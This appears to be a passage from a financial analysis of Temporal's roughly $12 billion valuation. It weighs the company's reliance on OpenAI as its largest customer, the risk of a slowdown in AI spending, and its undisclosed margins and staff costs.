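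Sapphire Ventures' *The Backbone of AI Agents* compares Temporal to Snowflake and Datadog, which grew with the move to cloud computing without having to build the applications their customers ran. The comparison is reasonable for the kind of product Temporal sells, but Sapphire picked two winners, and many other infrastructure companies of that period never became large.

Sapphire also cites an estimate by the consultancy BCG that the market for AI agents is worth about $12 billion and will exceed $50 billion by 2030. Temporal's higher revenue target would be about 7.5% of a $50 billion market, which is a lot for a supplier that charges 9 cents for a long agent run. But the estimate may be too low. OpenAI's revenue alone already runs at about $50 billion a year, though much of that comes from products other than agents.

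Temporal doesn't depend on agents alone, which is one of the stronger arguments for the valuation. Its customers include JPMorgan Chase, which uses it in regulated banking systems, and Snap, which uses it to handle 414 million Stories a day. By February, companies built around AI accounted for about a fifth of all the actions Temporal Cloud had ever handled (1.86 trillion of 9.1 trillion). Their share of current usage is probably higher, because they have grown recently. Still, banks and retailers will have to process payments and orders whatever happens to AI, and that business existed before the boom.

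Madrona reports that OpenAI's usage once jumped to 150,000 actions a second without notice and that Temporal handled the load. That makes it harder for a new rival to win the largest customers, who need to know that a supplier can handle sudden growth.

These firms all own shares in Temporal, so they gain if others accept their reasoning. The Next Web, which had no such stake, wrote that a $12 billion valuation assumes that reliability software will become a standard part of how companies run agents and that Temporal will keep a large share of what they spend on it. The first assumption looks safer than the second, because Amazon, Vercel and others now offer similar software as part of larger platforms.

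### Dependence on OpenAI

OpenAI is Temporal's biggest customer, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg in August. Temporal hasn't published OpenAI's share of its revenue, but it reported that OpenAI's use had grown 60-fold in less than a year. Growth like that could account for a good part of the company's headline figures.

Suppose OpenAI now pays Temporal $50 million a year, a fifth of its revenue, and paid about $1 million a year ago. Temporal's other established customers would then have increased their spending from about $82 million to $117 million. Their retention would be about 140%, which is still healthy, compared with 200% when OpenAI is included. If OpenAI then left, the run rate would fall to $200 million and the revenue multiple would rise to 63.

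OpenAI also has more ways to leave than most customers. Any customer can switch to the free server, but OpenAI already has its own engineers working on Temporal. Venkat Venkataramani, its vice-president of infrastructure, described building an in-house framework "powered by Temporal". Such a framework ties OpenAI's teams to Temporal's way of working, but if they write their code for the framework, OpenAI might be able to replace Temporal underneath it without rewriting everything. Even if OpenAI stays, the possibility of leaving puts it in a strong position to ask for lower prices.

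OpenAI shows no sign of planning to leave Temporal, and it has recently put a lot of work into using it more widely. The more immediate risk is that OpenAI's usage stops growing. Forlini cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, almost the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its own expectations. She also reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year.

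OpenAI can afford its Temporal bill. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, and $50 million a year would be 0.1% of its revenue. But a company that needs to save money may look for cheaper ways to run its software, and slower growth in images and agents would mean slower growth in actions. OpenAI's actions could still keep rising while its revenue stays flat, because people can make more images without paying more for ChatGPT.

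### Spending on AI

A wider slowdown in AI spending would hurt Temporal more than losing a few small customers. Temporal charges mainly for usage, so its revenue falls as soon as customers run fewer agents. Customers with annual commitments still owe the agreed amount, but they can commit to less the next year.

Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that insiders blamed OpenAI's flat revenue on customers who hadn't increased their spending. Temporal's retention depends on customers increasing theirs. But one company's bad quarter isn't evidence of a general decline. Forlini attributes part of the slowdown to a poorly received model and says that rivals are gaining customers. If users move from OpenAI to another company that runs on Temporal, Temporal may lose little.

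Investors have nevertheless reacted quickly to bad news about AI. On the day of the report about OpenAI, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, fell 12%. Temporal's shares don't trade on an exchange, so its valuation won't change until there is another deal. Investors agreed to the $12.55 billion valuation in September, before the news about OpenAI, and might not agree to it today.

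In February, when Temporal was valued at $5 billion, GeekWire asked Abbas about a possible AI bubble. He replied that people were already getting "real value" from AI. His main example was Abridge, a Temporal customer whose software takes notes so that doctors can pay attention to their patients. He also mentioned changes in research, coding, legal work and customer support.

That is a good answer to someone who thinks AI is useless, but it doesn't rule out a bubble, because investors can pay too much for shares in a company whose product works well. Temporal's 2022 round is a mild example, since the company's valuation barely moved for three years afterward.

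Abbas also expects that as software becomes cheaper to build, people will build more of it, increasing demand for Temporal. He may well be right that there will be more software, but cheaper programming also makes it easier for customers to switch suppliers or build their own systems. That could force Temporal to share the gains with them through lower prices.

### Profit

Temporal hasn't disclosed whether it makes a profit or published its gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after paying for the servers, databases and support that the service needs. That margin matters a great deal to the valuation. At 80%, Temporal would have $200 million a year to spend on staff, sales and research, compared with $125 million at 50%. The large customers who pay the least per action could be very profitable or barely profitable, depending on what those actions cost to run.

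Temporal's 570 employees are probably a substantial cost. If each costs $300,000 a year including benefits, the total is $171 million, about two-thirds of the run rate. A gross margin of 80% would leave $29 million for offices, marketing and everything else. With a margin of 50%, Temporal would lose money before paying for any of them.

Revenue is growing faster than the staff, which should help. GeekWire reported that Temporal had around 375 employees in February. If revenue was close to $100 million then, revenue per employee has risen from roughly $270,000 to $440,000. With another $550 million, Temporal can also afford to lose money for some time while it grows. A loss from hiring ahead of demand would be less worrying than one from selling actions to its largest customers below cost.
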